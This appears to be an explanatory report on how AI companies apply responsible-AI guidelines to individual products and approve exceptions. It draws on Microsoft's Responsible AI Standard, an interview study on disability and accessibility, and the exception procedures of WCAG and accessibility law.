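# How large AI developers apply central responsible-AI guidelines to individual projects and approve exceptions

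## From company principles to a launch decision

Responsible AI (RAI) is companies' work to find and reduce harms from AI systems, such as unfairness, unsafe output and loss of privacy. Large developers such as Microsoft and Google publish broad principles for this work and keep more detailed rules inside the company. Many of these rules are general because they cover very different products, so someone must work out how they apply to each project. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one large software company handles this. A central team usually reviews projects against the RAI guidelines, and a project that does not meet them needs senior leaders' approval before it can launch.

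Such arrangements are fairly new. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, the earliest from 2019. In the older studies, responsible-AI work was mostly improvised, either by individual advocates or by teams reacting to a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated jobs, steering committees and compulsory checklists, though staff still complain of limited training and uneven support from their organisations.

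Most internal rules and nearly all decisions about particular products are confidential, so outsiders rely on company reports, staff interviews, leaks and legal disclosures. Companies' reports on their own procedures give the most detail about who reviews what, but the company picks the examples. The case studies of a health assistant and an office agent in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), for instance, follow products that Microsoft went on to release, so they show little about how launches get refused. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while only three used contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work) and two ran controlled experiments. Most of what academics know about responsible AI in companies therefore comes from what employees remember and are willing to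 tell. Leaks and legal disclosures (documents that companies must release because of a lawsuit, a regulator or a statute) can reveal a single decision in detail, but they tend to surface after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary launches.

### From principle to engineering guidance

The internal rules come in layers. The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's rulebook for its product teams, is one of the few documents in which an outsider can trace an aim through all of them. Microsoft (2022) published the second version in June of that year and has since rewritten it, so the details below serve as a worked example rather than a description of current policy.

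At the top is a principle, a broad public statement of aim that sets no test. Microsoft has six, and its *Principles and approach* page gives the one on fairness as "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Nobody could use that sentence to decide whether a piece of dictation software passes or fails.

A guideline, one level below a principle, is an internal company rule that sets out what projects should achieve but leaves open what this means in a given case. Microsoft calls its guidelines "goals", and when it announced the Standard it described them as outcomes that teams "must strive to secure" (Microsoft, 2022). Goal F1 narrows fairness to quality of service, which should be similar for different demographic groups, including marginalised ones. Separate goals cover stereotyping and the allocation of things like jobs and loans. From F1, a team building dictation software knows it should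 care whether the software understands some speakers worse than others, but not which speakers to compare or how similar the results must be.

A requirement is a specific condition that a reviewer can check a project against before release. Under requirement F1.4, the team must write down, for each performance measure, any minimum level the system should reach for every group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Under F1.5, the team must then test the system against those figures.

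Engineering guidance, the most practical layer, describes how a team can meet a requirement. Recommendation F1.5.1, for example, recommends using Fairlearn "if appropriate for the system". Fairlearn is an open-source Python toolkit for measuring and reducing such differences.

The dictation team might settle on no more than eight wrong words in a hundred for any accent, and a gap of no more than three between the best-served and worst-served speakers. Those numbers are invented, because the Standard contains none. A reviewer can check that the team chose figures and tested against them, but the product team makes the first judgement about whether a gap of three words in a hundred is tolerable. If results for one group fall short, the team has to reconsider the design, though Microsoft concedes that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". The team must also record any "justifiable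 factors" behind a remaining gap (background noise is the example for speech recognition) and tell customers about the gap.

Microsoft's 2022 Standard is less precise on other subjects. For stereotyping and demeaning output, it sets no numerical targets. Teams plan an evaluation, carry it out and rework the system based on the results. Microsoft said it recommended a looser approach to mitigation here because techniques for reducing these harms lagged behind those for reducing unequal performance.

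The public text is also limited as evidence because Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before releasing it. Worked examples probably show most clearly how a company interprets its own rules, so the published Standard is least informative about how general requirements apply to real products.

The current version keeps the layered design but sorts the requirements differently. According to Microsoft, "core" requirements now apply to every AI model, platform service or application, and "scenario" requirements apply only in certain situations, such as when software acts on a user's behalf. Policy, engineering and research staff jointly maintain the engineering guidance. Other companies may have fewer layers, or more detailed guidelines on some subjects than on others. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, the responsible-AI guidelines were high-level, while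 the accessibility guidelines, which resemble the international standard WCAG, described specific faults and how to fix them.

### The people involved

The product team (the engineers, designers and managers who build the feature) is the first to decide how the rules apply to it, if only because the team fills in the forms. The team usually has a launch date to meet.

Many product teams can consult a responsible-AI specialist in their own division who knows the rules better than they do. Microsoft calls them "responsible AI champions". Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's own IT department, describes how champions advise developers and also review their impact assessments, which set out what a system is for and whom it could harm. The same person can therefore advise a team on a project and review it.

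The central review team is a company-wide group, outside the product team, that assesses projects against the guidelines. At Microsoft, this is the Office of Responsible AI, which also wrote the Standard. Central reviewers commonly take part in the launch review, which a product, feature or model must pass before release, but a company may leave routine cases to people inside its divisions.

Above them are senior leaders, who can commit money, move a launch date or accept a risk on the company's behalf. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead its Responsible AI Council, whose members are vice presidents from across the business. Microsoft's RAI leaders also regularly brief a committee of the board of directors. Microsoft says these briefings are meant to show the board what progress has been made and to include RAI in wider discussions of strategy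 and risk. This suggests that the board oversees the programme as a whole and leaves decisions on individual launches to management.

### A chatbot that remembers its users

An invented case shows where these people get involved. A company runs a popular chatbot that starts every conversation afresh. The product team proposes adding a memory so that the chatbot can recall a user's name, or that she is training for a marathon. Microsoft's Copilot assistant is a real example. According to Microsoft's privacy FAQ, Copilot remembers details such as names, interests and goals, but not demographic or other sensitive data, and users can edit or delete memories or switch personalisation off.

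The invented company has a guideline that products should keep no more personal information than users would expect. It also requires that users be able to view and delete stored personal information in every version of the product.

The embedded specialist questions an example in the team's impact assessment. A user has asked the chatbot for bread recipes and mentioned that she has been unable to eat gluten since her diagnosis. Remembering this would make the next recipe better, but it is also medical information. The product team argues that she volunteered it. The specialist answers that she did so to get a recipe, and would not expect it to turn up six months later while she is sharing her screen at work. Both readings of the guideline are reasonable, and the wording doesn't settle which is right. The specialist takes the question to the central review team, which decides that the chatbot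 may store the dietary preference but not the diagnosis. This decision interprets the guideline without changing it or exempting the project from it.

Two weeks before launch, a tester finds that the delete button works on the website but not in the phone app. Engineers need six weeks to fix it. Interpreting the requirement is little help, because it covers every version and the phone app plainly fails. The team could postpone the launch, or it could launch the memory feature on the website alone, which would meet the requirement without anyone's permission. To launch the phone app on schedule, it has to ask for an exception, which would let this project go ahead while the requirement stays in force for everyone else. A senior leader might refuse, or she might grant the exception for six weeks, provided that support staff delete memories by hand for any phone user who writes in.

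At the launch review, the reviewers look at the test results, check that the software discards diagnoses, and confirm that the support staff are in place before the company releases the feature.

Over the following months, three more teams propose products with a memory, and each asks the same question about medical facts. The central review team is tired of answering it case by case and proposes a new requirement that no product may store medical information unless the user has explicitly asked it to. When the company adopts this requirement, it revises its rules, and every later project starts from the revised version. The company has to decide separately whether the chatbot already on sale must change too.

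Microsoft handled memory in a broadly similar way. It put the memory feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot through its extra review for sensitive uses. During 2024 and 2025 it issued targeted guidance on new risks, including persistent memory, and by 2026 it had a Sensitive Interactions Policy for open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. Microsoft does not report which disputes over particular products, if any, led to the new policy.

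The steps are less tidy in practice than in an invented story. If the product team had persuaded the specialist that a delete button on the website was enough because every phone also has a browser, no senior leader would have heard about the broken app. A generous interpretation of a rule can have the same effect as an exception without leaving a signed approval. Counts of exceptions should therefore be treated with care, since a low number could mean that projects meet the rules or that reviewers read the rules loosely.

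### A separate family of rules for the most capable models

The rules in the chatbot example all come from the general RAI guidelines, which cover all AI products. Developers of the most advanced models may also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks from their most capable models. It sets thresholds and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. Microsoft first published its own, the Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025. It covers capabilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks two further risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system.

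The general guidelines determine whether the chatbot may remember a diagnosis. A frontier safety framework would apply to the chatbot's underlying model and cover questions such as whether that model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A team that adds a memory to a model already in use may never need to consult the framework, but the launch of a powerful new model can fall under both sets of rules. Microsoft has tried to connect the two by adding scenario requirements for frontier models to its rewritten Standard. These requirements are meant to lead teams to the same expectations as the framework.

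Both families help explain how companies apply their rules. General guidelines affect far more launches, but most of their text stays inside the company. Frameworks cover only a few models, but they are public, so anyone can compare versions and look for the conditions under which the developer allows itself to depart from them. Frameworks also raise the same practical problem as general guidelines, since someone has to judge whether a test result has crossed a threshold. It would be risky, though, to infer from a framework how the same company treats an everyday feature, because a chatbot's memory for diets may not get the full executive attention that a possible weapons capability is likely to get.

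## Two sets of rules in one company: what an interview study found

Outsiders can't learn from a rulebook like Microsoft's what employees do when a rule fits their project badly. Moharana and colleagues interviewed people at one large technology company about how its AI products affect users with disabilities. This subject falls under both the company's RAI guidelines and its older accessibility guidelines, which are meant to make its products usable by disabled people. The interviews therefore show how employees apply both sets to the same kinds of project.

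The researchers chose 25 people from the 81 they screened and spoke to each for about an hour. The group included engineers, data scientists, product managers, safety analysts and user experience (UX) specialists. The interviewers asked about real projects, then used thematic analysis, which means labelling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into recurring themes. This method is good for discovering what kinds of problem exist, but it can't show how common each kind is, because a theme may be based on two or three vivid accounts.

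Twenty-five interviews is a normal number for this field, so the sample's size is less of a concern than its makeup. People who volunteer for a study of disability and AI probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do. One safety analyst said she had signed up to make it "super clear that we need to do better here". The researchers also usually interviewed only one member of any team, so when a UX manager complains about the hardware group, for instance, the study doesn't include the hardware group's account.

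The paper does not name the company. Its authors say they worked there, and five of the six list Google or Google Research as their affiliation, while the lead author, Sanika Moharana, lists Carnegie Mellon University. Working inside the company gave them access to rules that outsiders never see, but it also meant their employer had an interest in what they published. In 2020 Google introduced a review of staff papers on "sensitive topics" and in at least three cases asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Moharana and colleagues do not say whether their paper went through such a review. If it did, the reviewers still left in staff accounts of layoffs, chaos and a voice product without captions.

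### The two sets side by side

The paper summarizes both sets of rules in two paragraphs. It reproduces no text from either set and quotes no participant on how the rules work overall. The table below follows this summary, and an empty cell means that the paper gives no information on that point.

| | Accessibility guidelines | RAI guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Age | In place for many years | Adopted more recently |
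| Level of detail | Very detailed: they identify specific problems, the effects on users and how to fix them, and separate required criteria from optional ones | General: someone has to interpret them for each project |
| Who checks a project | Usually the product team itself | Typically a central review team |
| How often the company revises them | At regular intervals | More rapidly, with an update under way during the interviews |
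| Who approves exceptions | Senior leaders | Senior leaders |
| Whether exceptions are temporary | Usually | |

The rules' different levels of detail may explain why different people check them. A product team can see for itself whether a video has captions, but under a general rule about unfair output, someone has to decide what counts as unfair, and a company may want the same people to decide each time. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't explain why the company divided the work this way.

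The study does not indicate whether RAI exceptions are usually temporary too, so that cell remains empty. A temporary exemption works best when the team knows what the repair is and can promise a date for it, as it usually can with missing captions. A team whose image generator produces stereotypes of disabled people may not be able to promise a date. Leaders could respond with a short exception and a second review, or with an open-ended exception.

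The authors also give no figures for exceptions requested, granted or refused under either set of rules. Both kinds of exception go to senior leaders, but it is impossible to tell whether one is easier to get. The closest the interviews come to describing exceptions is two accounts of products with known faults, and neither mentions an exemption. A UX manager described a voice product that lacked captions, which were "really an accessibility requirement", and an engineering manager admitted that his team's product had shipped without being very accessible. The authors attribute failures like the missing captions to rushed launch schedules and gaps in staffing. The UX manager said there was no accessibility representative to remind everyone. By that account, the team missed a clear and detailed requirement because nobody was looking out for it.

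### Faults that neither set clearly covers

The company wrote its accessibility guidelines for conventional apps and websites on phones and computers. They clearly cover an image without a text description, but a model that repeats negative stereotypes about disabled people seems to fall more under the responsible-AI guidelines.

Much of what participants described is harder to classify. One had taken an American Sign Language class by video call and always had to turn off a feature that automatically frames the speaker's face, because it cropped out the signing hand. The feature interfered with signed conversation, even though its buttons may all have been properly labeled and nothing about it was insulting. A data scientist worried about a voice product that relied on active conversation. People with speech disabilities would probably be unable to use it, or to report the problem through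 it. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Moharana and colleagues wrote that AI systems may cause harms that "do not fit neatly into existing accessibility classifications".

Staff at this company often could not tell whether a problem fell under the accessibility rules or the RAI rules, and there was generally no procedure for deciding. The choice matters because it determines who checks the problem. If a team treats the face-framing fault as an accessibility problem, it checks its own work against a list that may not mention the fault, so the fault can pass unnoticed. If the team treats it as an RAI problem, central reviewers might take it up, but only if they notice it or someone tells them. The two sets of rules could also conflict, as when a safety filter blocked descriptions of images for blind users although sighted users could see the images themselves.

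An expert could have settled some of these questions, but experts were hard to find. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered a central accessibility team with office hours and a contact link. She or he said that support had recently become self-service, with templates instead of a person to ask. A researcher saw this kind of change as part of a regular swing between central and distributed review. The UX manager with the uncaptioned voice product had found an accessibility specialist on a related project, but lost that contact after a reorganisation and layoffs. A safety analyst said that a year earlier she could have named the right person to ask.

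### Tests built around race and gender

Participants involved in RAI review said that tests focused on race and gender, and sometimes age, nationality or religion. One said that disability "was never a focus area". Another opened an internal review document during the interview and pointed out that its safety section had few examples about disability. A researcher who helped product teams plan their tests had suggested adding disability to the usual categories, but the teams generally ignored the suggestion or crossed it off, sometimes citing a lack of resources.

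A safety analyst recalled a team working on software to detect people in images or video. The team had compared results by gender, skin tone and age, but seemed confused when she asked about people with disabilities or physical differences. No rule excluded disability, so the omission arose when teams interpreted the guidelines. A general demand that a product work equally well for different groups is only definite once somebody lists the groups to test. Microsoft's 2022 fairness goal left product teams a similar choice.

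Even willing teams had trouble getting the data. One interviewee said the company aimed for about 10% of its research participants to have a disability of any kind, which is two people in a study of 20. A team whose image generator had produced problematic pictures of people with limb differences wanted to consult people with prosthetic limbs, but the company's three standard screening questions were too coarse to find them. In another case, a data scientist couldn't understand some speech recordings. A colleague said they most likely came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm it, and the data scientist left them out of the analysis. Dropping such recordings can make a speech product look better than it is, because the results no longer include the speakers it serves worst.

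Some obstacles came from rules meant to protect people. One UX researcher wanted to study how well the company's internal IT support worked for colleagues who use assistive technology, such as software that reads a screen aloud. Approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities and never ran the study.

Three Microsoft employees have since tried to supply a missing test. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) contains 175 prompts about disability, covering twelve kinds of harm. The three drew up the list of harms after workshops with more than 100 people, working with disabled contributors who could veto any category they did not recognise as a real harm. Three language models answered the prompts, and two annotators from a group of four with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers. After a fifth person settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the answers counted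 as harmful.

That figure overstates the danger in everyday use, since more than half of the prompts were deliberately written to provoke harmful answers. But about one in seven of the ordinary questions also drew a harmful answer. For example, when asked how a blind person could cook an egg, a model suggested touching the hot pan to see if it was done. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The differences between disability groups are more useful for planning a test. Answers about blindness and low vision were harmful 37.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning disabilities, so a team that added a single overall score for "disability" could still miss the group it served worst.

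### Which faults should stop a launch

RAI reviewers at the company that Moharana and colleagues studied sometimes noticed a disability problem, but they had no clear way to tell whether it should block the launch or whose job it was to raise it. One safety analyst said her team pointed out accessibility issues when they were "particularly salient", but admitted that nobody had defined the phrase. In practice, she asked whether a fault looked "extra bad". For some launches, her team had not told product teams to make sure their products worked with a screen reader, which she regarded as a gap.

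Whether a product works with a screen reader is a fairly concrete question, so the company could make it a requirement for every RAI review without much argument. A requirement on harmful model output would be harder to agree on, as the labels collected by Kim and colleagues illustrate. Pairs of annotators disagreed about 27% of the answers, although all the annotators knew the subject well and had experience of disability. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.31 overall and only 0.09 for answers that might express pity for disabled people or glorify them. Agreement was highest on physical danger and stereotyping.

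A company could therefore write a firm rule against physically dangerous advice sooner than one against pity. It would probably still have to rely on someone's judgement about pity, but it could choose who decides and ask them to record their reasons. That would be better than leaving each analyst to judge privately how bad a fault looks.

### Who has to fix a fault

Teams that agreed a problem was serious could still disagree about who should fix it. The same UX manager worked on software that ran on another team's hardware. The hardware team would ask who was going to fix an accessibility problem, her team would say it was the hardware team's job, and the problem went back and forth "like a hot potato".

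Generative AI adds more teams to the argument. One participant's team had built an application for creating content, a second team had developed the generative model inside it, and outside customers used the result. The participant asked who was responsible if the model drew some groups of people more often than others. The application team would see the fault but might be unable to change the model, while the model's builders might never see the application in use. Deng and colleagues report the same difficulty between companies. Developers of a general-purpose model may have no access to data from its users, and the firms that build on the model may know little about its design.

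Money was often the underlying issue. A research manager said his accessibility projects always raised the question of who would pay for the user studies, data and staff. He thought product teams should budget for disabled users from the start instead of expecting somebody else to pay.

These disputes are relevant to exceptions, although the paper does not make the connection. An exception normally goes to a particular project. If a product inherits a fault from another team's model, the product team may have to request an exception and promise a repair it cannot make. The team that built the model could make the repair, but it may have no launch at stake and so no reason to hurry. Senior leaders with authority over both teams could set the model's builders a deadline, though the study gives no example of this.

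In the meantime, some employees did the work without being asked. The UX manager spent about six months adding accessibility to her product's requirements, borrowing testers from another team and reminding colleagues about it, until a manager found money for a formal role. Volunteers from different identity groups, including disabled people, tried to provoke harmful output from the company's models. A network of disabled employees collected feedback on products and lobbied to make accessibility one of the company's annual goals. Deng and colleagues describe the spread of formal RAI roles, but attention to disability at this company still depended heavily on individual advocates.

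### How typical the company is

Some independent evidence supports the findings on accessibility. For *How Accessibility Practitioners Promote the Creation of Accessible Products in Large Companies* (2021), Azenkot, Hanley and Baker interviewed 30 practitioners at 13 large technology companies in 2018 and 2019. Seventeen belonged to central accessibility teams, six worked inside product teams, and seven promoted accessibility on top of another job. The central teams were small and relied on product teams to do most of the work. Several practitioners described internal guidelines based on WCAG, and four said their companies had combined various laws and guidelines into a single internal standard.

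Neither the self-checking in the table nor regular updating was universal. At one of the 13 companies, the central team checked shortly before release that each product delivered the accessibility features its team had promised. One practitioner complained of an outdated internal guide that nobody maintained in an organised way, and another distrusted guides whose authors he could not identify.

The table's best-supported entry on the RAI side is that the guidelines are general. More than 100 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that RAI policies, processes or tools were too abstract to apply to real projects. One of those papers was a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, who reported trouble applying the guidelines published by large technology companies. But most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and complaints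 about abstract guidance are not evidence of who signs exceptions or how long exceptions last. The table's entries on those two points are based on a few sentences that insiders at one company wrote while the RAI rules were changing.

The two sets of rules also differ less than the table suggests. One practitioner told Azenkot and colleagues that software could check at most 30% of the roughly 70 items on his company's accessibility list, and that people had to test the rest by hand. Another had worked on virtual reality, which had no accessibility standard. Nobody had yet made a screen reader for three-dimensional space, so his team had to invent its own rules, though he would have preferred an established standard. Accessibility specialists working on a new technology were in much the same position as RAI reviewers, which suggests that the two sets differ partly because of how long people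 have had to learn what goes wrong.

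## How accessibility standards work and how they allow exceptions

The accessibility rules at the company that Moharana and colleagues studied resemble the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making digital content usable by people with disabilities. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes WCAG in full, so outsiders can trace a broad aim to a specific test. They can rarely do this with a company's AI rules. Accessibility laws are also public, including the conditions under which an organisation may depart from them.

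### From principle to test

W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the current version, has layers, much like Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. It starts from the four principles that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. "Robust" means that browsers and assistive technology, such as screen readers, can interpret the content reliably.

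The principles are divided into 13 guidelines. Guideline 1.4, for example, asks authors to make content easier to see and hear, partly by separating the foreground from the background. The goal is sensible, but two designers could disagree about whether a page meets it.

People can settle many of these arguments by checking content against the success criteria, each of which is a single testable statement that the content either passes or fails. Version 2.2 has 86 of them. *Information technology — W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, ASN, says the criteria are not specific to any technology. W3C could therefore keep criteria from 2008 in force while the tools for building websites changed.

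Each criterion is set at level A (the most basic), AA or AAA. An organisation that aims for AA must also meet everything at A, a total of 55 criteria in version 2.2. Laws usually require AA. W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole websites, because some kinds of content can't meet all the AAA criteria.

A page conforms only if all of it meets every applicable criterion at the chosen level, so a single unlabelled button is enough for it to fail. If the page is one step in a process, such as buying a train ticket, the other steps must conform as well.

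The most practical layer is W3C's techniques, which are worked examples of how to meet a criterion, often with sample code, along with common ways of failing it. The techniques are optional, so a developer who meets the criterion another way still conforms.

### One criterion with a number and one without

Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires most text to contrast with its background by at least 4.5 to 1. The tester works out the ratio like this:

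contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 and L2 are the relative luminance, or brightness, of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen.

One example is grey text with the colour code #767676 on a white page. The red, green and blue parts of this grey each have a value of 118 out of 255, or about 0.463. A screen's brightness doesn't rise in proportion to that value, so the tester converts it by adding 0.055, dividing by 1.055 and raising the result to the power of 2.4, which gives about 0.1812. A colour's luminance is a weighted average of its three converted parts, in which green counts most and blue least. The parts of a grey are equal, so its luminance is also about 0.1812. White has a luminance of 1. Adding 0.05 to each luminance and dividing 1.05 by 0.2312 gives a ratio of about 4.54, so the text passes.

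The next lighter grey, #777777, has a luminance of about 0.1845 and a contrast ratio of about 4.48, so it fails. Hardly anyone could see the difference between the two greys, but all testers who calculate the ratio will reach the same result.

W3C set one contrast threshold for everybody, based on a judgement about which readers it should accommodate. It started from 3 to 1, the minimum that older standards recommended for readers with ordinary sight. It then raised this by half to make up for the contrast sensitivity that people lose when their eyesight declines to 20/40, which is typical at about the age of 80. Microsoft's 2022 Standard, by comparison, required each product team to decide how large a gap between groups of users was acceptable.

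Even the contrast criterion requires a little judgment. Large text needs a contrast ratio of only 3 to 1, and logos are exempt. When white text runs across a photograph, the tester has to choose which part of the photograph counts as the background.

Criterion 1.1.1, at level A, requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", and it sets no numeric threshold. A screen reader speaks this text aloud to someone who can't see the image. If a town council uses a photograph of a bridge in a notice that the bridge has closed, a good text alternative might be "Cracks in the eastern pier". In a tourist brochure, the same photograph might need "Stone bridge over the river at sunset". If the picture is only decoration, the author should mark it so that screen readers skip it. Software can detect that the text is missing, but someone has to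 know why the picture is there to judge whether the text is good.

Websites often fail to meet even the requirements that software can check. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs an automated test each year on the home pages of a million leading websites. In 2025, 18.5% of the images on those pages had no text alternative, and 13.4% of the rest had a questionable one, such as a file name, the word "image" or a repeat of the text beside it. The test can't detect a well-written description that doesn't match the image, so the real share of poor descriptions is probably higher.

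### Why WCAG changes slowly

W3C published WCAG 2.0 in 2008, 2.1 in 2018 and 2.2 in October 2023. According to W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2*, the latest version added nine criteria, removed an obsolete one about parsing a page's code, and left the rest essentially the same. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC, approved the text as ISO/IEC 40500:2025 on 21 October 2025, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*.

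One reason for this stability is that W3C is separate from the companies that use WCAG. A product team facing a launch date can argue about what a criterion means, but its managers can't rewrite it. Another reason is backward compatibility. e-Include's *WCAG 2.2 explained* points out that a page that meets version 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0, so a supplier whose contract names an old version can safely work to the new one. W3C now treats the deleted criterion as met by any ordinary web page. Companies therefore rarely have to undo earlier work when a new version appears.

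Governments have also written WCAG into law. Laws take far longer to change than company policies, and they can continue to require an older version after W3C has published a newer one. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers the technology of US federal agencies, still uses WCAG 2.0. A 2024 rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers state and local governments, uses version 2.1. LoPresti (2026), in *ADA Title II and Section 504*, notes that the rule requires the text of 5 June 2018, although W3C issued a later edition of 2.1 in May 2025. The rule's first deadline is in April 2027, when the required text will be almost nine years old.

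Fixing the text has not ended disputes about what it requires. In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the US Department of Justice complained that the 2018 text links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time. It argued that these pages alter the requirements, so governments lack fair notice of what the law demands. The National Federation of the Blind, an advocacy organisation that is suing over the extension, calls the department's description of WCAG inaccurate. The Federation seems to be formally right, because W3C treats its explanations and techniques as optional help. But the department has a practical point, because a developer who wants to know what "equivalent purpose" means will probably read the current explanation. A change to that explanation can therefore affect what people build even when the criterion stays the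 same.

W3C has been working on a more thorough rewrite, WCAG 3, since 2016. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) mentions early speculation that it might appear in 2023 and now gives 2028 as the earliest date. Even that may be optimistic, since HTML5 Accessibility (2026) quotes draft minutes from January 2026 in which the working group doubted that it could reach Candidate Recommendation, a late but not final stage, within four years. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*, WCAG 2 will remain valid for several years after WCAG 3 is finished.

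The September 2026 draft of WCAG 3 would still require content to meet every core requirement to conform, but it also uses tags to rank the requirements by what could happen to a disabled person if content fails them. The most serious tag is for immediate physical harm, followed by an unreasonable increase in financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk, then barriers, which can prevent someone from proceeding, and friction, which can hinder them. An organisation could report that it had dealt with harm and risk before it fully conformed. The safety analyst who told Moharana and colleagues that she asked herself whether a fault looked "extra bad" had no such scale. W3C is still consulting on the idea and on an alternative that would turn the tags into a score.

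### Who may depart from the rules

Some exceptions in accessibility law limit what a rule covers. For instance, Section 508 does not apply to national security systems, and the Title II rule leaves out certain archived web pages. Other exceptions require somebody to decide that a particular product or service does not have to comply fully.

The two main grounds for an exception are fundamental alteration and undue burden. A fundamental alteration is a change that would make the product or service into something different. *Understanding Section 508 Exceptions*, guidance from the US General Services Administration (GSA), gives the example of staff who need a small, portable device when the only accessible equivalent is bulky. An undue burden is a significant difficulty or expense relative to the resources available. Under Section 508, an agency has to consider all the resources of the programme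 concerned, so it can't claim an undue burden just because it set aside too little money for the software.

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), allows exceptions on similar grounds but calls the second a "disproportionate burden". It covers many consumer products and services, including computers, e-readers, online shops and banking. It has applied to services since 28 June 2025, with longer transition periods for some existing contracts and equipment. Lawmakers wrote its requirements as general objectives that should be precise enough for an authority to check, which puts them somewhere between a WCAG guideline and a success criterion.

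| | Section 508 | ADA Title II | European Accessibility Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | US federal agencies | US state and local governments | Businesses that supply the listed products and services |
| Who decides on an exception | A "responsible agency official" chosen by the agency | The head of the public body or that person's designee | The business itself, with no particular signatory |
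| What they must write down | Why, and to what extent, compliance would cause the burden or alteration | The reasons for the conclusion | An assessment, which the business keeps for five years |
| What they still owe disabled people | Access to the information by alternative means | Any other action that provides the benefit or service as far as possible | Whatever compliance would not cause the burden or alteration |
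| When they must reassess | No fixed period in the Standards | No fixed period | For a service that claims a burden: when it changes, when an authority asks, and at least every five years |

The rules differ most in how senior the decision-maker must be. Under Title II, eCFR's *§ 35.204 Duties* reserves the decision for the head of the public body or a designee, and the body has to prove its case. Section 508 lets each agency choose the official. GSA says that for a fundamental alteration, this may be the same person who researched the product, so an employee could in effect approve their own request. Decisions about an undue burden normally involve managers or lawyers as well.

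*Section 508 Exceptions Request and Approval Process*, which GSA updated in July 2025, recommends a stricter procedure. A named official signs each decision and records its conditions, the plan for alternative access and an expiry date. Exceptions should last 12 to 36 months and be reviewed every year, and the agency should keep the file for at least five years after the exception expires. GSA also suggests quarterly or annual reports on how many exceptions exist, how many have lapsed and whether the promised repairs are happening. These steps would prevent a temporary exception from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it, but agencies may design their own procedures.

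A European business assesses for itself whether it qualifies for an exception. The Act's chapter on exceptions, *Fundamental alteration of products or services and disproportionate burden to economic operators*, requires the business to tell the relevant national authority that it is relying on an exception and to provide the assessment on request. The smallest businesses don't have to notify the authority. A business that has received outside money to improve accessibility may not claim a disproportionate burden.

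### A later deadline for everyone

In April 2026 the Department of Justice gave every state and local government more time to comply, whether or not it could show a burden. The deadline for those with at least 50,000 residents moved from 24 April 2026 to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water boards, now have until 26 April 2028. The change took effect four days before the first of the original deadlines. *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026) still listed the new dates as current on 28 November. The Department of Health and Human Services made a similar change for organisations it funds. Those with 15 or more employees have until 11 May 2027, and smaller ones have until 10 May 2028.

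The change applies to everybody, so it revises the rule's timetable rather than granting an exception. The technical requirements stayed the same. The Department of Justice considered relying on individual exceptions but rejected the idea. It argued that governments would have had to spend time assessing their burdens and writing up their reasons, and that residents could still have sued them. The department also said it had overestimated how much staff and technology governments had. One school association had warned that the original deadlines could push schools into box-ticking.

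The National Federation of the Blind had already told the department that no government had to take on an undue burden, even without a delay. Its complaint, *NFB v. DOJ* (2026), accuses the two departments of ignoring reasonable alternatives and the harm to disabled people, and of changing the dates without asking the public first. A general delay spares a struggling school district some paperwork, but it also gives an extra year to cities that could have complied on time, and none of them has to explain why. The department acknowledged that some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them.

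The court had not ruled by 21 August 2026, according to LoPresti, and the rule may change. The SBA Office of Advocacy called for its withdrawal in *Advocacy Recommends that DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026), arguing that it exceeds the department's legal powers. The department has said that it may propose less burdensome provisions. It first asked the public about a web accessibility rule in 2010, abandoned the effort in 2017 and resumed it in 2023. The minimum contrast ratio stayed at 4.5 to 1 throughout, but towns got several different answers about when they had to comply.

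### Do stable rules apply themselves?

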